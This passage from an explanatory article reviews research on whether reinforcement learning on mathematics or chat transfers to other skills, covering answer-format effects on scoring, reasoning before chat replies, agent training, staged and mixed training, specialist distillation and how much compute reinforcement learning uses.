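| None further | 43.6 | 54.9 | 51.4 | 20.8 | 26.0 |
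| Mathematics, verifier | 46.8 | 56.7 | 56.6 | 23.3 | 27.2 |
| Web questions, verifier | 42.6 | 54.3 | 54.4 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 47.8 | 56.1 | 54.4 | 29.9 | 31.4 |
| Chat, reward model | 47.2 | 56.7 | 51.6 | 35.1 | 45.9 |

Chat training raised the MATH500 score by 3.6 points, about half the gain on Qwen, and hardly changed either programming score. With one run per setting, 18 more correct answers out of 500 are weak evidence that chat training improves math.

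The comparison with Qwen is confounded because this Llama model had already been post-trained. The researchers chose it because the Llama base model doesn't follow instructions reliably. Shao and colleagues found that models already trained with reinforcement learning gained little from nearly any reward, so Llama's smaller gains could reflect its earlier training rather than its model family.

Training on mathematics with a verifier raised the AlpacaEval win rate of Qwen's base model from 4.3 to 29.9, but it added only 2.5 points on Llama, which could already answer users. Qwen's gain probably came from learning to give an answer and stop, rather than from strong transfer of mathematical skill to conversation. Before training, 25.6% of its Arena-Hard responses ran to the length limit, and afterwards only 3.2% did. Further improvement in conversation required a reward for conversation quality.

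### From mathematics to everything else

A larger body of work covers how mathematics training affects other skills. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 public reasoning models and found that many had improved at mathematics without improving elsewhere. The training method predicted transfer better than the model's size or family did. Models trained with reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other skills, while those trained by imitation often lost some.

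These models differed in many ways, so the researchers also trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. They trained one to imitate correct solutions from a larger model, and the other using GRPO with a reward for correct answers.

| Test | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
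| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning avoided the losses that imitation caused, and it improved programming by 11 points even though the training included no programming problems. Huan and colleagues found that it also changed the model's probabilities and internal representations less than imitation did. Learning from its own responses puts less pressure on a policy to change how it handles unrelated requests than copying another model's style does.

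Much of the table may again reflect the format of the answers. A 14-billion-parameter model that gets only 10% of simple conversational questions right, or 2.3% on HaluEval, is probably answering in a format the test can't parse. The instruction-following score, where the base model already did well, rose by less than a point.

The researchers measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other tests by the relative gain in mathematics. Low starting scores inflate this ratio. On tests that need little reasoning, the model trained with reinforcement learning scores +29.3%, but nearly nine-tenths of that comes from CoQA, where its score of 28.2 is almost three times the starting score. A second version trained by imitation, on solutions without long reasoning, scores +742% on the other reasoning tests, almost entirely because of ACPBench.

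In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how much of the apparent transfer can be explained by answer format. Mathematics training usually teaches a model to put its final answer in a marked box, and many scoring programs check the box first. In one example, a base model ends with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained model puts the letter B in a box. Both are right, but a program that reads only the box marks the base model's answer wrong. On 500 science questions, the measured gain from training was 30.6 points with a box-only program and 9.8 points with a program that accepted a clearly stated answer in either form.

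Lyu applied this check to four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each a base model and a version trained on mathematics with a verifier. On three multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and science, the average gain was 22.5 points with public scoring programs but 4.0 with Lyu's program, so 82% of the apparent transfer was a change of format. The figure was 77% when language models read the responses independently.

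The share was 79% when the prompt asked for a box and 86% when it didn't, and one pair of 32-billion-parameter models showed almost no format effect. Lyu also applied some of the scoring programs to tests that the programs' developers hadn't used them for, so the 82% doesn't apply directly to published results. On MATH-500, where both models already boxed their answers, the format effect was close to zero for programs that read only the box. This supports taking the mathematics gains in Yin and colleagues' experiment at face value, and being more careful with gains on multiple-choice tests.

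### Reasoning before a chat answer

Models trained with a verifier usually write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This habit might help with chat, since people also plan when they draft an essay or a weekly menu. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) found that the benefit isn't automatic, since reasoning models trained on mathematics did worse than ordinary chat models on a test built from real users' requests.

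The researchers then trained models to reason before answering chat requests. Each model wrote its reasoning and then a response, and a reward model scored only the response. They also trained a counterpart to each model in the same way but without reasoning. The training used about 7,500 real user requests and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers had first trained most of these models to imitate reasoning and answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

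In all six pairs of models trained with GRPO, the model that reasoned scored higher on the average of three chat tests, by 3.3 to 8.2 points. It also wrote better fiction in five of the six pairs. But it did worse in four pairs on MMLU-Redux, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, including one pair where it scored 5.5 points lower.

Reasoning therefore helps in conversation, but these models learned to use it there by being rewarded for good conversation. That is closer to applying a successful training method to a new task than to transferring a skill. The models trained on mathematics were still 10 to 25 points behind on chat and creative writing, and further reinforcement learning on mathematics didn't close the gap.

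### Long tasks with tools

Transfer would be especially valuable for agents, which use software over many steps, because their practice environments are expensive to build. Surge AI, a company that sells such environments, trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars and files. Tasks generally took 25 to 40 or more rounds of tool use. Training began with demonstrations because the base model succeeded too rarely for reinforcement learning to work.

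Partial credit also helped. When only complete success counted, 16.8% of the tasks produced any reward within four attempts, compared with 82.7% when the reward was the fraction of criteria the model met.

| Test | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Unseen tasks from the training collection | 17.3 |
| Toolathlon | 9.6 |
| τ²-Bench | 5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 | 3.5 |

The last three are public tests that Surge AI kept out of training. The gains shrink down the list. Among the public tests, the largest gain is on Toolathlon, but Surge AI named its training collection after that test, and some of the gain may come from similarity between their tasks. The trained model also became better at finishing its work, which is a more general improvement. In a library catalogue task, earlier versions would read all the necessary files but never write the list of changes, while the final version wrote the file and checked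 it.

This is transfer between kinds of agent work, and the company has a commercial interest in finding it. Beam's improvement at web browsing after training on mathematics, science and programming is transfer between less similar skills. Neither result measures transfer from chat training, and Yin and colleagues left long tasks with tools to later work. Writing a pleasant, well-organised reply takes little of the persistence that such tasks require, so the gains chat training brings on short mathematics problems are a poor guide to how it would affect an agent.

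### Training one model with both rewards

Developers who want a model to be good at both chat and mathematics can train it on both kinds of prompt, together or in turn, rather than rely on transfer. Yin and colleagues tried several combinations on the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
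| Mixed, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Mixed, verifier for mathematics | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Mathematics with verifier, then chat | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat, then mathematics with verifier | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

Training on a mix of chat and mathematics kept most of the gains from each. The researchers conclude that using a verifier for the mathematics half slightly improves mathematics and somewhat lowers chat quality. The loss in chat quality seems real, but the gain in mathematics is doubtful. When they repeated the run that used the reward model for both halves, it scored 80.6 on MATH500 and 14.4 on AIME, about the same as the version with the verifier.

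Training in sequence, with the verifier first, gave the best mathematics scores. Finishing with mathematics instead lowered the AlpacaEval win rate from 61.2 to 52.2, so later training can undo some of what a model learned earlier. The two-stage models also had twice as much training as the others, so it is hard to attribute their results to the order alone.

Larger projects have trained models in a sequence of stages for years. By Lambert's account, Tülu 3's developers began with about a million demonstrations, which laid the basis for mathematics, coding and following general instructions. Training on preferences then made the model much better at conversation and improved other skills. A short final stage with verifiers strengthened mathematics and similar skills without losing the others.

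InstructGPT's training centered on preferences, whereas DeepSeek-R1's used them mostly to refine a model already trained to reason. DeepSeek fine-tuned its base model on more than 100,000 filtered examples of reasoning from R1-Zero, then trained it with verifiers until it stopped improving. The next stage was fine-tuning on examples from rejection sampling, roughly three quarters reasoning and one quarter general requests. A last round of reinforcement learning used verifiers for reasoning problems and reward models for general requests.

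### Specialists and a single student

Many developers now train specialist models from copies of one fine-tuned model, then merge them. Lambert credits Xiaomi's January 2026 report on MiMo-V2-Flash with the first description of the modern merging method, multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

"On-policy" means that the final model, the student, learns from its own responses. After the student answers a prompt, the specialist for that kind of prompt calculates the probability it would have given each token of the answer. Training makes a token more likely if the specialist gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely if the specialist gives it a lower one. If the student gave a token 20% and the specialist 60%, the token's signal is log(0.6/0.2), or about +1.1.

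This gives the student feedback on every token, whereas a verifier gives one reward for the whole response. It also avoids a weakness of ordinary imitation, in which a model trains only on another model's text and never learns to recover from its own mistakes.

According to Lambert, Kimi K3 had nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each had more than ten. Not every developer uses this method, and some add further stages. GLM-5, for example, went through three rounds of reinforcement learning before distillation.

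Training ten specialist models would make little sense if training on one skill reliably produced the others, so developers evidently expect to need separate data and rewards for most of the skills they care about. But the popularity of specialists doesn't prove that transfer is weak, because they also let teams work in parallel and prevent one skill's training from damaging another's before the models are merged.

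### How much computing power reinforcement learning takes

What a model could learn from training depends partly on the amount of training. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used less than 2% as much compute as GPT-3's pre-training. For newer models, Lambert compares GPU hours.

| Model | Pre-training (GPU-hours) | Reinforcement learning (GPU-hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 5% |
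| Beam (October 2026) | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | Over 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | About 0.11 million | About 0.44 million | About 4 times |

The figure for Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, is rougher than the others because the company didn't say how many GPUs it used for pre-training. GPU-hours exaggerate the share of reinforcement learning, which spends much of its time generating responses and uses the chips less fully. Lambert also shows an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training grew from 5% to 55% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing power between early 2024 and late 2026, while pre-training fell from 67% to 7%.

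Each of Yin and colleagues' runs took 20 to 27 GPU-hours. Such a short run can hardly have taught Qwen3 much new mathematics, which is another reason to think that chat training mostly brought out what the model had already learned. Beam's reinforcement learning took roughly 300,000 times as many GPU-hours, so these short runs can't show whether training on chat requests would keep improving mathematics at that scale.
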